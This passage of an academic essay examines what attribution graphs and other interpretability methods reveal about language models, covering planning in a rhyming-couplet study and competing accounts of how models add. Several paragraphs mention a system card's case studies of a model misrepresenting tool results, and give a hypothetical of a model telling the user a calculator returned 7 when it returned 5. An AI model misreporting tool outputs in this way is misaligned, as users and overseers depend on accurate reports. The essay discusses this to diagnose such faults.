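In interpretability research, Creel appears mostly as a citation. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025), which argues that the field should work more closely with philosophers, mentions Creel once, in a list of philosophical works cited in research on causal abstraction. Causal abstraction is a framework for testing whether a simpler high-level description matches what happens inside a network. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), which sets out the framework,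 cites Creel. Raleigh and Knoks (2025), in *Clarifying the Opacity of Neural Networks*, cite both Creel and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*.

### What knowledge of one run is good for

A task may require only partial knowledge of one run. Creel holds that one kind of transparency can be enough for a particular goal, and offers the three-way distinction as a way to find out which kind. Williams and colleagues similarly think that different ways of dividing a network into parts may suit different aims, such as controlling outputs, understanding generalization or detecting deception.

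Some questions concern only one run. When Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote that it had added 36 and 59 by carrying the 1, its claim was about a single calculation. The graph alone is evidence against that claim, even if the model carries the 1 on other sums.

Legal questions can also be about single cases. Creel cites the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect in May 2018, as giving people affected by automated decisions a right to an explanation. A person whose loan application was rejected wants to know why. A general description of how the lender's system works might not tell them which facts about their finances mattered.

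Another use is finding artifacts, which are results or behaviours that the designers did not expect or want. In Creel's example, Google researchers used a visualization method, DeepDream, to study an object-recognition network. They started with random noise and repeatedly altered it to look more like whatever the network classified as a dumbbell. The resulting pictures contained dumbbells, but also forearms and biceps lifting them. The researchers suspected that the network had never seen a dumbbell without an arm holding it. Engineers usually correct such problems by retraining, for example with more pictures of dumbbells on their own.

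Creel counts this as an increase in run transparency because it revealed something about the training data. The example fits the definition only loosely, since the pictures took many steps to produce and showed what the network associated with dumbbells in general, not how it had classified one photograph. Creel also points out that calling the arms an artifact involves a judgement about what a dumbbell is, because people make dumbbells to lift them.

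Developers have begun to use attribution graphs to investigate models before release. In the alignment assessment reported in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic experimented with several interpretability methods, including attribution graphs, as "practical tools for investigating model behavior". The assessment also included case studies of odd behaviours, such as misrepresenting tool results and unexpectedly switching languages.

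A graph of one run could help engineers diagnose a specific mistake. Suppose a model calls a calculator, which returns 5, and then tells the user that the calculator returned 7. A graph for the token "7" might show that the token came mostly from the model's own earlier estimate of the answer, not from the calculator's reply. Engineers would then have a likely cause for this mistake, but they would need to examine other conversations to learn how often this happens and whether every such mistake has the same cause.

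How useful the explanation is also depends on who receives it. Creel says that a step-by-step account of a diagnostic system's computation would be useless to doctors, who want a short list of symptoms, but could help the people who build and maintain the system. An attribution graph with dozens of nodes is more useful to engineers than to a person whose loan application was rejected.

### Safety and knowledge of the whole system

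Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, argue that explaining single cases is not enough for safety. They accept that some methods can adequately explain particular instances of a system's behaviour. But a system in use will encounter untested inputs, and there are usually far too many possible inputs to test them all. To anticipate how the system will respond, developers need to know its functional organization, meaning what its parts do and how they work together to produce its behaviour.

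Kästner and Crook's main example is CLIP, a model trained to predict which text accompanied an image on the internet. Researchers found that if they stuck a paper label with the word "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. Ordinary reliability tests had not revealed this weakness. A method that highlighted the label as the important part of the image would not have explained why CLIP relied on the writing more than on the fruit. Researchers found the explanation by studying the model systematically and identifying neurons that respond to both images and text. They could then predict what CLIP would do with writing in other images. Kästner and Crook ask readers to imagine a similar weakness in a system that scans for weapons at an airport.

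An attribution graph for the apple might have been more informative than a highlighted region, because it could have traced the answer "phone" to a unit that the writing had activated. But to predict the model's mistakes in other settings, the researchers would also need to know that the unit responds to pictures of phones, and they would have had to look at its activity on other images to learn that.

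Kästner and Crook distinguish explanations by scope. A local explanation covers one output, such as a single classification. A global explanation gives some information about the whole model, such as the average effect of one input variable on its outputs. A holistic explanation captures the model's entire functional structure. They want interpretability researchers to aim for holistic explanations, though they say no existing global method comes close to producing one.

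Under this classification, an attribution graph is local even though it describes internal mechanisms. The survey *Explainability of Large Language Models* (2025) instead contrasts local explanations, which justify a specific output, with mechanistic interpretability, which aims to explain how a model works in its entirety. Attribution graphs use the methods of mechanistic interpretability but have the scope of local explanations, so they don't fit fully into either category.

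Kästner and Crook describe work by Chris Olah and colleagues on InceptionV1, an image classifier, to show that more general explanations are possible. Olah's team found neurons that seemed to detect curves and followed their connections back through the earlier layers. They concluded that the network first detects simple edges, then combines these into lines and early curves, and finally into curves. The circuit involves about 50,000 parameters, but a few English sentences can describe its algorithm.

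The evidence for this description came from many inputs. The researchers checked the neurons' responses to natural images, then used artificial ones to test whether the neurons detected curves in general or only certain curved objects. One of them also set the weights of a new network by hand so that it followed the proposed algorithm, and the new network responded to the same images in much the same way as the original. Kästner and Crook regard this as a severe test, one the description would probably have failed if it were false.

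Their examples don't support their conclusion that safety requires knowledge of the entire system. The discovery about CLIP concerned one type of neuron, and the curve circuit is a small part of InceptionV1, so neither explains a whole model. Yet knowing about the neurons in CLIP was enough to predict an important kind of failure. The examples do support a weaker conclusion, that safety seems to require knowledge that holds across inputs. A graph of one run doesn't provide that knowledge.

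Kästner and Crook do not dismiss narrow methods either. They compare individual methods to instruments such as EEG, which measures the brain's electrical activity but cannot reveal the brain's structure. In their view, mechanistic interpretability differs from other research on explaining AI mainly in how researchers combine their methods and test the results. A graph of one run could contribute by suggesting what to examine next. After seeing the graph for 36+59, for example, researchers could check whether the feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" has the same effects on 16+79 and 46+29.

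## The case that a graph shows part of the algorithm

Even if the graph for 36+59 describes only a single run, it could still reveal part of how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds. Similarly, the trace of Program A on input 4 doesn't show whether the program is A or B, but it correctly shows a step that both contain, looking up a small square in a table.

### How Creel classifies LIME and DeepDream

In Creel's examples, whether an explanation gives run or functional transparency doesn't depend on how many outputs it explains. Creel counts LIME as functional transparency, although it explains one classification at a time, and counts DeepDream's pictures as run transparency, although they concern dumbbells in general.

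LIME's list shows how the system decides, even if only for one patient, and it could expose an odd rule the system has learned, such as treating toe injuries as a sign of short-sightedness. The arms in the dumbbell pictures, by contrast, were a clue to the training data. The boundary isn't sharp, because Creel says the pictures also reveal something about the trained algorithm. Still, if Creel is right about LIME, covering only one output doesn't prevent an attribution graph from giving some functional transparency.

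Like LIME, a graph uses a linear description that fits near one input and reduces a huge computation to something a person can read. But LIME fits a weighted sum of a few factors from outside the system. The diagnostic system it explains weighs hundreds or thousands of tiny factors and never produces a list of symptoms. Creel therefore calls LIME's account an "ersatz explanation" wrapped around the program's true functioning, and doubts it would help much in finding faults in the original system.

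Applied to "calc: 36+59=", LIME would vary the prompt and probably show that the answer depended on both numbers. The result would be the same whether the model carried the 1 or used parallel paths. The graph can distinguish these methods because it describes steps between the numbers and the answer. If LIME's result counts as partial knowledge of the algorithm, the case for counting the graph seems stronger.

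One weakness of this argument is that the steps in a graph belong to the replacement model. Ameisen and colleagues warn that even a transcoder that reproduced every MLP output perfectly on its training texts might have learned a different function, and the difference would show up only on unusual inputs. Until researchers test a graph on the original model, it too could be an ersatz explanation, though a more detailed one.

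LIME also comes closer to a general rule because it covers similar inputs. Its weighted sum gives a rough prediction for a patient with the same headache but no sneeze, whereas the graph for 36+59 gives no prediction for 36+58.

A critic could also argue that LIME shouldn't count as providing functional transparency at all, since functional transparency is supposed to be knowledge of how the whole works, and Creel concedes that LIME leaves the overall decision space unexplained. The comparison therefore refutes the argument that a graph can't be about the algorithm because it explains one output, but it doesn't establish that the graph provides functional transparency, except in the weak sense in which LIME does.

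### Parts and connections seen on one run

A graph looks most like the architecture diagrams that Creel associates with structural transparency. Its features or supernodes are the boxes, and its links are the lines. Lindsey and colleagues compare their work to that of neuroscientists producing a "wiring diagram" of the brain.

Creel doubts that a map of parts is enough for a neural network, whose units are tiny, simple and very numerous. For example, a perceptron, an early kind of artificial neuron, adds up its weighted inputs and outputs 1 if the total exceeds a threshold. Suppose it has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and both weights are 1. With a threshold of 1.5, it outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1, so it computes AND. With a threshold of 0.5, it outputs 1 if at least one input is 1, so it computes OR.

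A diagram of the parts looks the same in both cases. A record of what each input contributed on a run where both were 1 also looks the same, since each added 1, the total was 2, and the output was 1. That record doesn't show whether the perceptron needed both inputs to be active or only one. Finding out would require looking up the threshold or observing a run with a single active input.

Features are larger and more meaningful units than neurons, which addresses part of Creel's worry. A graph gives each feature's contribution on one prompt but, like the perceptron's record, doesn't directly show which contributions were necessary for the result. Researchers can find out by consulting the transcoder's fixed weights or by changing features in the original model, but both go beyond reading the graph.

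Software engineers have long had to decide how much to trust structure they observe on particular runs. Ernst's *Static and dynamic analysis* contrasts two approaches. Static analysis examines the code and draws conclusions that hold for every input but may be vague. It might establish only that a function never returns a negative number, when the function in fact returns the absolute value of its input. Dynamic analysis observes the program as it runs. Its results are exact for the observed runs but "may not generalize to future executions", and it can be hard to know whether a pattern comes from the program or only from the chosen inputs. Ernst notes that dynamic analysis can show that a program has errors but not that it has none.

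The same asymmetry applies to connections. Suppose an engineer records which functions call one another during one run. If the record shows function F calling function G, the program definitely contains that call, but if it shows no call from F to H, the program may still make that call on another input. So the structure seen on one run counts as knowledge of what the program contains, but gives very little evidence about what it lacks.

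A standard attribution graph has no nodes for inactive features, so it can leave out part of the algorithm. For example, Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku declines to answer questions by default. Its "can't answer" features are active unless features for a familiar name suppress them. The model therefore answers a question about the basketball player Michael Jordan but declines one about the unknown "Michael Batkin". The "can't answer" features matter to the answer about Jordan because they are inactive, so a researcher who saw only the Jordan graph would miss a large part of why the model answered. Ameisen and colleagues identified such features by comparing prompts with known names to prompts with unknown ones.

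Structural transparency should also help a person predict how a program will treat new inputs. Someone trying to predict the steps for 36+58 from only the graph for 36+59 would find a feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" but none for "ends in 6 plus ends in 8". They could reasonably guess that the model has the second feature too, but they would not have seen it.

A single graph therefore shows less than a wiring diagram, which includes idle connections. It is more like a recording of which connections carried signals during one task. Ameisen and colleagues use "connectome", the neuroscientists' term for a complete map of connections, for the fixed weights between features, but they add that even these weights describe the replacement model and not necessarily the original. A single graph gives at most partial structural transparency, since it shows only some of the parts and some of the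 connections between them.

### What one case can prove or refute

Partial knowledge can still settle some general questions. A universal claim covers every case in a domain, such as "the model never plans ahead, on any prompt". An existential claim requires only one case, such as "the model plans ahead on at least one prompt". If $P(x)$ means that the model plans ahead on prompt $x$, then

$$\exists x\, P(x) \iff \neg\, \forall x\, \neg P(x)$$

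Let $P(x)$ mean that the model plans on prompt $x$. The claim that the model plans on at least one prompt, $\exists x\, P(x)$, is equivalent to the claim that it is not true that the model fails to plan on every prompt, $\neg\forall x\, \neg P(x)$. One real case of planning proves this claim, and prompts without planning can't disprove it, however many there are. But that case doesn't establish that the model always plans, $\forall x\, P(x)$, or how often it does.

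This reasoning is sound, but it needs evidence that planning occurred in the one case. The poem that Lindsey and colleagues studied is a good test because they expected to find no planning.

### The rhyming couplet

The second line of a couplet has to make sense and rhyme with the first. A model could improvise, choosing a rhyme only when it reached the last word, or it could plan, settling on possible last words before starting the line and writing towards one of them. Since language models produce text one token at a time, the researchers guessed that Claude 3.5 Haiku improvised. According to *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, they had set out to show that it didn't plan. They expected a graph with two parallel paths meeting at the last word, one ensuring that the word made sense and the other that it rhymed.

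The prompt asked for a rhyming couplet and gave the first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues built a graph for the word "rabbit" and found that important features were active at the newline token, which marks the line break, before the model began the second line. Features at the word "it" activated features for rhyming sounds, which activated features for the candidate words "rabbit" and "habit". These supported features at the end of the second line that promoted the output "rabbit". Other features promoted words with the "ab" sound in "grab".

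Since the graph describes the replacement model, the researchers tested it by changing features in Claude 3.5 Haiku itself. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features at the newline, the model wrote a line ending in "habit". When they injected a feature for "green", taken from another poem, the model wrote a sensible line that ended in "green" and no longer rhymed. They then suppressed "rabbit" and "habit" while adding "green", at one position after another. This affected the last word only when done at the newline.

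The graph for the word "like", in the middle of the line, also contained the "rabbit" features, which promoted features for comparisons such as "like a". Suppressing the "rabbit" features changed the wording to suit "habit". When the model rewrote the entire line, with 500 samples per experiment, it restructured the line to lead up to the new ending.

Finally, they injected "rabbit" and "green" features into a random sample of 25 poems. The model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. For a poem that began "The clouds are gray, the raindrops fall", injecting the "green" feature led the model to write "And all the world is wet and green". One published success for "rabbit" ends in "hare", which suggests the feature may represent the animal as well as the word.

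### Why this counts as planning

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* sets two conditions for planning. In forward planning, a representation of a later word causes the model to produce that word. In backward planning, the representation also causes the model to write earlier words that prepare for it. Finding a later word in a model's activity is not enough to show planning. The paper gives the example of a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. Someone could predict its future outputs from its internal activity, but it would have nothing to plan.

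A model completing "The capital of Texas is Austin" could satisfy the first condition without the second. It might represent "Austin" as soon as it reads "Texas", and removing that representation might prevent it from writing "Austin". But it would still write "is", because "is" fits any capital. In the couplet, the change from "rabbit" to "habit" is evidence of forward planning, and the effect on the words before the rhyme is evidence of backward planning. So the experiment on the middle of the line is stronger evidence against improvisation than the change of rhyme.

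Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, separates the claims that steering works at a single position, that this position is the newline (well before the rhyme), and that features for the planned word are active there before the line begins. The first claim alone is compatible with improvisation, because a change just before the last word could push the model directly towards the injected word. The result is evidence of planning because the position is early and features for the planned word are already active there.

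Jacopin also notes that Lindsey and colleagues do not give the strength of their steering. This makes the experiment harder to repeat, because in Jacopin's tests the best strength varied 25-fold between set-ups, and exchanging one injected feature for another could change the apparent effect by four orders of magnitude. The omission doesn't explain the couplet result, though, because an arbitrary strong disturbance might spoil the line but would be unlikely to produce a coherent new one that led up to the chosen word.

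The couplet therefore refutes the claim that Claude 3.5 Haiku never plans ahead, at least by the definition of planning in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*. Someone who uses the word only for deliberately comparing several courses of action could ask for more evidence. Lindsey and colleagues say that the model considers more than one ending, since the "rabbit" and "habit" features were both active, but they leave open how a model might represent more complex plans.

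### How often the model plans

Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in about half of the poems they investigated. They suggest that in the rest, the transcoder may lack features for the planned words, or the model may not always plan. The model planned in about half of these poems if the transcoder missed no plans, and in more if it missed some. This figure is not an estimate for poetry in general.

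The 70% from the injection experiment measures how often the model follows a plan that researchers have inserted. A model could do this often and still form few plans of its own.

Lindsey and colleagues caution that all their case studies are "existence proofs" and may not extend to other prompts, and this caveat therefore applies to planning too. They describe the cases as a biased sample, shaped by what their tools can detect, and say that even the successful ones reveal only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. But a transcoder may use different features on different prompts to represent what is really one mechanism, so the researchers regard the generalization they can detect as a lower bound.

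Anthropic's summary for a wider audience is less careful. It lists as a finding that "Claude will plan what it will say many words ahead", which a reader could easily take to mean that Claude generally does this. The evidence from poems supports only the claim that Claude sometimes plans ahead, and it would still support that claim if the next hundred poems showed no planning.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* studied the Qwen-3 family and found that the model with 14 billion parameters, or adjustable weights, could plan one word ahead. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", it activated features for "accountant" and so chose "an" over "a". On couplets, the same model usually began the second line with little planning, then took the required sound from the first line when it neared the end. When the rhyme features were steered toward a new rhyme, larger models produced it about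 40% of the time; without steering, they rhymed correctly about 60% of the time. But the lines written under steering prepared for the new rhyme no better than the original lines did. The paper concludes that models acquire "piecemeal planning abilities", not a single mechanism for every task. A graph showing "accountant" before "an" would therefore have been a poor guide to how the same model writes poetry.

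Jacopin looked for planning at the newline in four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters and did not find it. In one of them, Gemma 2 2B, steering at the newline made the injected word the first word of the next line in 703 of 720 samples, but did not change the rhyme at the end. This result might have been due to the features themselves, so Jacopin also tested that model without a transcoder, using pairs of poems that were identical through the third line except for that line's last word, which set a different rhyme. Jacopin replaced the model's entire internal state at the newline after the third line with the state from the other poem. The next line took the other poem's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 samples, compared with 4 when nothing was changed, a difference small enough to be chance. The state at the newline did carry information about the third line's last word, but the model made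 no detectable use of it for the rhyme.

Jacopin rightly calls this a boundary condition and not a refutation of the original result. Claude 3.5 Haiku could have a plan even though none was found in a much smaller model. But the finding does count against assuming that the couplet result holds for language models in general.

The position of the plan also varies. *What's the plan?* (2026) found signs of planning even in the smallest models it tested, though the signs were weaker there. Steering worked at the last word of the first line in all of its models, but at the newline in only some, including Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict the rhyme from a model's activity. In the Qwen3 and Llama-3 families, the newline predicted the rhyme clearly better than later positions only in the largest model. A model could choose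 its rhyme at the end of the first line without storing it at the newline, so these results conflict less than they seem to. Probes can also detect information that the model never uses.

A single validated graph therefore supports a claim of the form "on this prompt, this model produced this output partly through these steps." The word "partly" is needed because the graph leaves out some of the computation and the model often uses several paths at once. The claim should include only steps that researchers have confirmed by changing features in the original model. For the couplet, the supported claim is that Claude 3.5 Haiku represented "rabbit" before starting the second line, and that this representation influenced both the line's wording and its last word.

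## The case that the model has no single algorithm to find

Anyone who asks for the algorithm behind 36+59 assumes that Claude 3.5 Haiku has a single method of addition, short enough for a person to state. If it has no such method, researchers may be unable to achieve functional transparency, however many graphs they draw.

Creel uses Lenhard and Winsberg's work on climate models to describe programs with this problem. Scientists build a climate model by joining sub-models of the atmosphere, oceans, ice and vegetation, and they adjust the whole each time they add one. Over the years this takes more and more kludges, which are local fixes that make the software work but have no theoretical justification. Nobody can say that a kludge improves the treatment of raindrops or carries out a known statistical method. So a climate model can appear to have a tidy high-level algorithm, but the kludges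 it needs in order to run change what that algorithm is.

Creel's other example is genetic programming, which produces programs by repeatedly recombining and mutating the best of a large pool. The winning program implements an algorithm, but it can be so long and unintuitive that people understand only what class of algorithms it belongs to.

Language models could have both problems, because training rewards any change to the weights that reduces error, principled or not. Addition is a useful test case because researchers already know several compact methods that a model might have learned, and can look for them.

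### A bag of heuristics

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) studied four openly available models: GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, and the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3. The prompts were bare addition, subtraction, multiplication and division problems, such as "226 - 68 =". The researchers kept only problems that the model answered correctly.

They first replaced the activity of one component at a time with its activity on another problem, such as 21+17, and measured the effect on the answer. In the smaller Llama model, a few attention heads and most of the MLP blocks accounted for 96% of performance. The answer became readable from the model's activity about halfway through the layers. From there on, about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough to produce it.

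The researchers then plotted each important neuron's activity against the two numbers in the problem. One neuron was active on subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and it raised the scores of answers in that range. Others responded to an even first number, a certain remainder or a pattern of digits. Nikankin and colleagues call each of these rules a heuristic. They matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to at least one type of heuristic. They counted a match when the prompts that most activated a neuron overlapped enough with those the heuristic should cover.

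No single heuristic identifies the answer, but several together can. In this simplified example for 226 − 68, only the first rule comes from the study, and each rule adds one point to the answers that fit it:

| Rule | 148 | 157 | 158 | 168 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result between 150 and 180 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Result between 140 and 160 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Result ends in 8 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

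To test whether the heuristics caused the answers, the researchers switched off all the neurons for one type of heuristic. Accuracy on problems that fitted the type fell by an average of 29%, from 95%, and fell less on other problems. They also switched off the neurons whose heuristics matched a particular problem. This lowered accuracy far more than switching off the same number of unrelated neurons. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 matching neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage of training they examined, which counts against the idea that the heuristics had replaced an earlier, tidier method.

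Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than following a robust algorithm or simply memorizing the sums. They acknowledge that people defined the types of heuristic, so the models may use different ones.

### The Clock

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, reached a different conclusion about some of the same models. They tested GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, and began with how the models represent numbers. They found that a model's internal state at a number $a$ closely fits a combination of nine quantities: $a$ itself, and a pair

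$$\cos\left(\frac{2\pi a}{T}\right),\quad \sin\left(\frac{2\pi a}{T}\right)$$

for each of the periods $T = 2, 5, 10, 100$.

Each pair gives the position of a dial hand that completes one turn every $T$ numbers. Adding two numbers means adding their turns. On the dial with $T = 10$, 36 puts the hand at six tenths of a turn and 59 puts it at nine tenths. Together they make fifteen tenths, which leaves the hand at five tenths, so the last digit is 5. On the dial with $T = 100$, the hand ends at 95 hundredths. Neighbouring answers are 3.6 degrees apart on that dial, but 36 degrees apart when $T = 10$ and 180 degrees apart when $T = 2$. The dials with smaller $T$ therefore help to separate 95 from 94 and 96.

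Kantamneni and Tegmark call this method the Clock, a name from earlier work on small networks. In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the two numbers' dials to the end of the prompt. MLP blocks in layers 14 to 18 then build the dials for the sum, and later blocks convert those dials into scores for the answer.

To test whether the model uses the dials, the researchers gave GPT-J a sum with the wrong first number and inserted a state representing the right one. The full original state raised the correct answer's score by 8.34 at the most effective layer. The nine-quantity version raised it by 7.21, and a standard statistical compression of the same size raised it by 6.13. So the dials contain most of the information the model needs about the number.

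The evidence is weaker for the central step, in which the dials for 36 and 59 become the dials for 95. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the model uses an identity such as

$$\cos(a+b) = \cos(a)\cos(b) - \sin(a)\sin(b)$$

but they could not isolate this calculation. They also found weaker evidence for the Clock in Llama 3.1 8B than in the other two models, and they accept that it could be "one method of an ensemble".

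### How far the two accounts conflict

The accounts differ partly because the researchers began by studying different parts of the model. Nikankin and colleagues sorted neurons by the problems that activated them, while Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted curves to the model's overall state and only later to its neurons. A neuron that is active whenever the sum ends in 5 can correctly be described both as a remainder heuristic, under the first approach, and as part of the dial of 10, under the second.

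The disagreement is about whether the neurons form a system. If the model uses the Clock, the neurons jointly turn the same few dials, whereas in a bag of heuristics they implement unrelated rules whose effects happen to add up to the right answer. Nikankin and colleagues accept that models use periodic features but consider them only part of a more complex mechanism.

Later studies found similar parts without settling how they are organized. *Modular Arithmetic* (Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2025) identified separate groups of neurons for the units, tens and hundreds, and showed that intervening on one group could change the corresponding digit of an answer. Arora and colleagues searched the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B for the kinds of addition features that Ameisen and colleagues had found in Claude 3.5 Haiku, and found them. They noted that Nikankin and colleagues had already seen the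 same ones.

The best evidence of a system comes from *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "what month is six months after August?" The model first adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. When the researchers copied part of its internal state from a month question into an ordinary addition problem, the model gave the predicted sum, or that sum plus 100, in over 60% of cases, and it never answered with a month.

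Most of the addition in one layer depended on 28 neurons, about 0.2% of that layer's MLP block. Switching them off cut accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the block's other neurons cut it only to 86%. The 28 neurons fall into groups with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and each group computes the sum modulo its period. In the group with period 2, one neuron responds to odd sums and another to sums of two even numbers. Each looks like a heuristic on its own, but together they compute the sum modulo 2.

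This result partly reconciles the two accounts, because it shows how neurons that look like separate rules can carry out a periodic computation. But it covers only one layer of one model. When only the 28 neurons were active, most of the remaining errors involved two large numbers, so the group probably lacks some neurons with long periods. Feucht and colleagues also did not work out how the model gets from 14 to February.

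Finding dials in another model would not show that it uses them in the same way. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports that models with similar representations of a concept can differ fundamentally in functional structure. In models trained only on addition, whether periodic structure appears depends on how numbers are split into tokens. Longer sums may also need an additional mechanism. *Close enough?* (2026), an investigation of multiplication errors, cites evidence that answers to ten-digit additions are often off by one because noise pushes an internal carry signal across a digit boundary.

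By late 2026, several groups had found periodic representations of numbers and small sets of important neurons, but had not shown that these amount to one algorithm. Most of the evidence comes from models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, on problems whose answer is a single text token. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) studied a related skill and found that a combination of heuristics described the models' behaviour better than the alternatives. But it cautions that its methods cannot rule out exact computation, and that a model may use both.

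### Several mechanisms in one model

Beckmann and Queloz expect such mixtures to be normal. They think a language model can contain memorized fragments of text, shallow heuristics and compact circuits that embody a general principle, and that the more sophisticated mechanisms do not necessarily replace the simpler ones. They recommend asking which mechanisms perform a given task in a given model, rather than what kind of mechanism language models use in general.

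One of their examples is Othello-GPT, a small language model trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Although it never saw a board, it developed an internal record of which discs were where. When researchers altered the record, the model produced moves that were legal only on the altered board. But it relied less on the record near the end of a game. The researchers hypothesize that simpler heuristics take less computation than using the record once few moves remain.

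If they are right, Othello-GPT chooses moves by using its record for most of each game, but not all of it. An explanation of one move from the middle of a game would not show the change.

Still, a model that changes methods can have an algorithm. Program A looks up the squares of small numbers in a table and multiplies to find the squares of large ones, and a person who knows both methods and the point where it switches knows its algorithm. A description of Othello-GPT would need to include when the model switches to the heuristics. Mechanisms that operate at the same time, as the paths for 36+59 do, are harder to describe, because a general account must also include how much each contributes on different inputs.

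### Whether a short description can be accurate

In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that anyone could reduce a model stored in terabytes to a paragraph. If someone could, they argue, engineers could probably make the model itself far smaller. They compare AI models to the weather and the brain, complex systems in which huge numbers of parts interact weakly. Meteorologists do not forecast rain by tracking individual molecules, and Hendrycks and Hiscott think researchers should likewise study patterns across many neurons.

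One reply is that a general algorithmic claim covers only a stated domain, such as sums of two-digit numbers, so it doesn't have to summarize the whole model. Most of those terabytes have nothing to do with addition. The argument about smaller models is also weak for a single skill, because a network can carry out a simple method inefficiently. A pocket calculator adds with a handful of rules, yet language models use thousands of neurons to add. A short description of the method therefore doesn't imply that the network is small.

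Hendrycks and Hiscott's point about edge cases is harder to answer. A short description keeps the main pattern and drops the exceptions, where safety problems often arise. The research on arithmetic has this weakness because Nikankin and colleagues looked for circuits using only problems that the models got right, and Kantamneni and Tegmark used only such problems in their intervention experiments. GPT-J gets about one in five of the 10,000 sums wrong, so those experiments leave out a substantial part of its behaviour.

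The AI Frontiers article also cites a study of Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, in which the components that researchers had identified worked less well after a slight change in the format of the task. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, offer some contrary evidence. They gave three Llama 3 models the same problems as bare arithmetic, Python code and stories, and found a core of neurons that mattered in all three formats. When a model solved a problem in one format and failed in another, copying these neurons' activity from the success to the failure corrected over 97% of addition and subtraction errors. But the neurons are in the later layers and many respond to the result itself, so the copying may simply have supplied the finished answer.

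Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, conjecture the opposite, that people can understand the algorithmic structure of networks that generalize, which use regularities in their training data to handle new data. They call this the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. In the strong version, people can understand everything important for such a network's behaviour, and in the weak version they can understand most of it. Their reasoning connects structure with compression. A swinging pendulum, for example, has structure because one equation and its starting conditions reproduce all its positions without a list.

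Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that interpretability research needs the principle to be true, and that they offer no arguments for it. They worry mainly that a network might rely on "alien concepts", which no explanation could make clear to people. Arithmetic heuristics are not alien in this sense, because anyone can understand a rule like "the result is between 150 and 180". The difficulty is that there are thousands of such rules. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also allow that networks sometimes fall back on memorized answers or "bags of faulty heuristics", so the principle doesn't guarantee a compact account of addition. Its weak version could be true even if every edge case remained unexplained.

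### Whether a list of heuristics is an algorithm

Someone who believes there is an algorithm to find can reply that a finite list of heuristics, with a rule for combining them, is one:

```
for each heuristic in the list:
    if the problem fits it:
        raise the scores of the matching answers
return the answer with the highest score
```

This is a definite procedure that always ends with an answer. When Nikankin and colleagues deny that the models use an algorithm, they mean a single, cohesive one like the school method, so the dispute is partly about what "algorithm" means.

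But by the same reasoning, the model's billions of weights, with instructions for multiplying them, are also an algorithm. Every model would then have one, and people could have a complete copy of it without knowing the high-level rules that functional transparency requires. To provide that transparency, the list must be short and general enough to count as such rules.

For addition in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, Naganna and colleagues assigned about 2,300 heuristic labels to the neurons shared by all three formats, counted on the bare arithmetic problems. A table of every sum of two whole numbers with an answer up to 999 would have about 500,000 entries, roughly 200 times as many, although each label also needs details such as where a range begins and how strongly the neuron affects the scores. The school method needs only the 100 sums of single digits and a rule for carrying.

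The labels belong to eleven families, such as ranges and remainders of the result. A person can easily learn that the model combines evidence from eleven kinds of rule, but can't predict from this what the model will answer or when it will be wrong. Knowing which heuristics apply to a problem isn't enough either. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 problems that the model got right with 50 that it got wrong, and found that the wrong ones had more matching heuristic neurons on average. The difference was that those neurons raised the correct answer's score slightly less on the problems the model got wrong. The outcome depends on numbers that a list of parts leaves out, as with the perceptron that could compute either AND or OR.

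To tell high-level rules from a mere inventory, it helps to see how much the list grows when the domain does, because no particular length separates the two. The school method of addition stays the same when the numbers go from two digits to three, while a table of every sum becomes 100 times longer. A bag of heuristics would fall between them, since a rule about last digits still works for larger numbers but rules about ranges need new entries for new ranges. Kantamneni and Tegmark found a sharp break at 100 in how GPT-J represents numbers, so a description of how it adds two-digit numbers may need new entries to cover larger ones.

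A long list can also be manageable if a shorter rule generates its entries. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted 27 constants to each of 4,587 neurons in GPT-J, about 124,000 numbers in all, but the Clock takes only a few sentences to explain. In Creel's terms, those sentences would give functional transparency if they are true, and the constants belong to structural transparency. A short rule also covers the 28 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B fairly well, because a handful of periods accounts for what they do. A list of heuristics that people can only look up one at a time has no such rule, even if each heuristic is clear.

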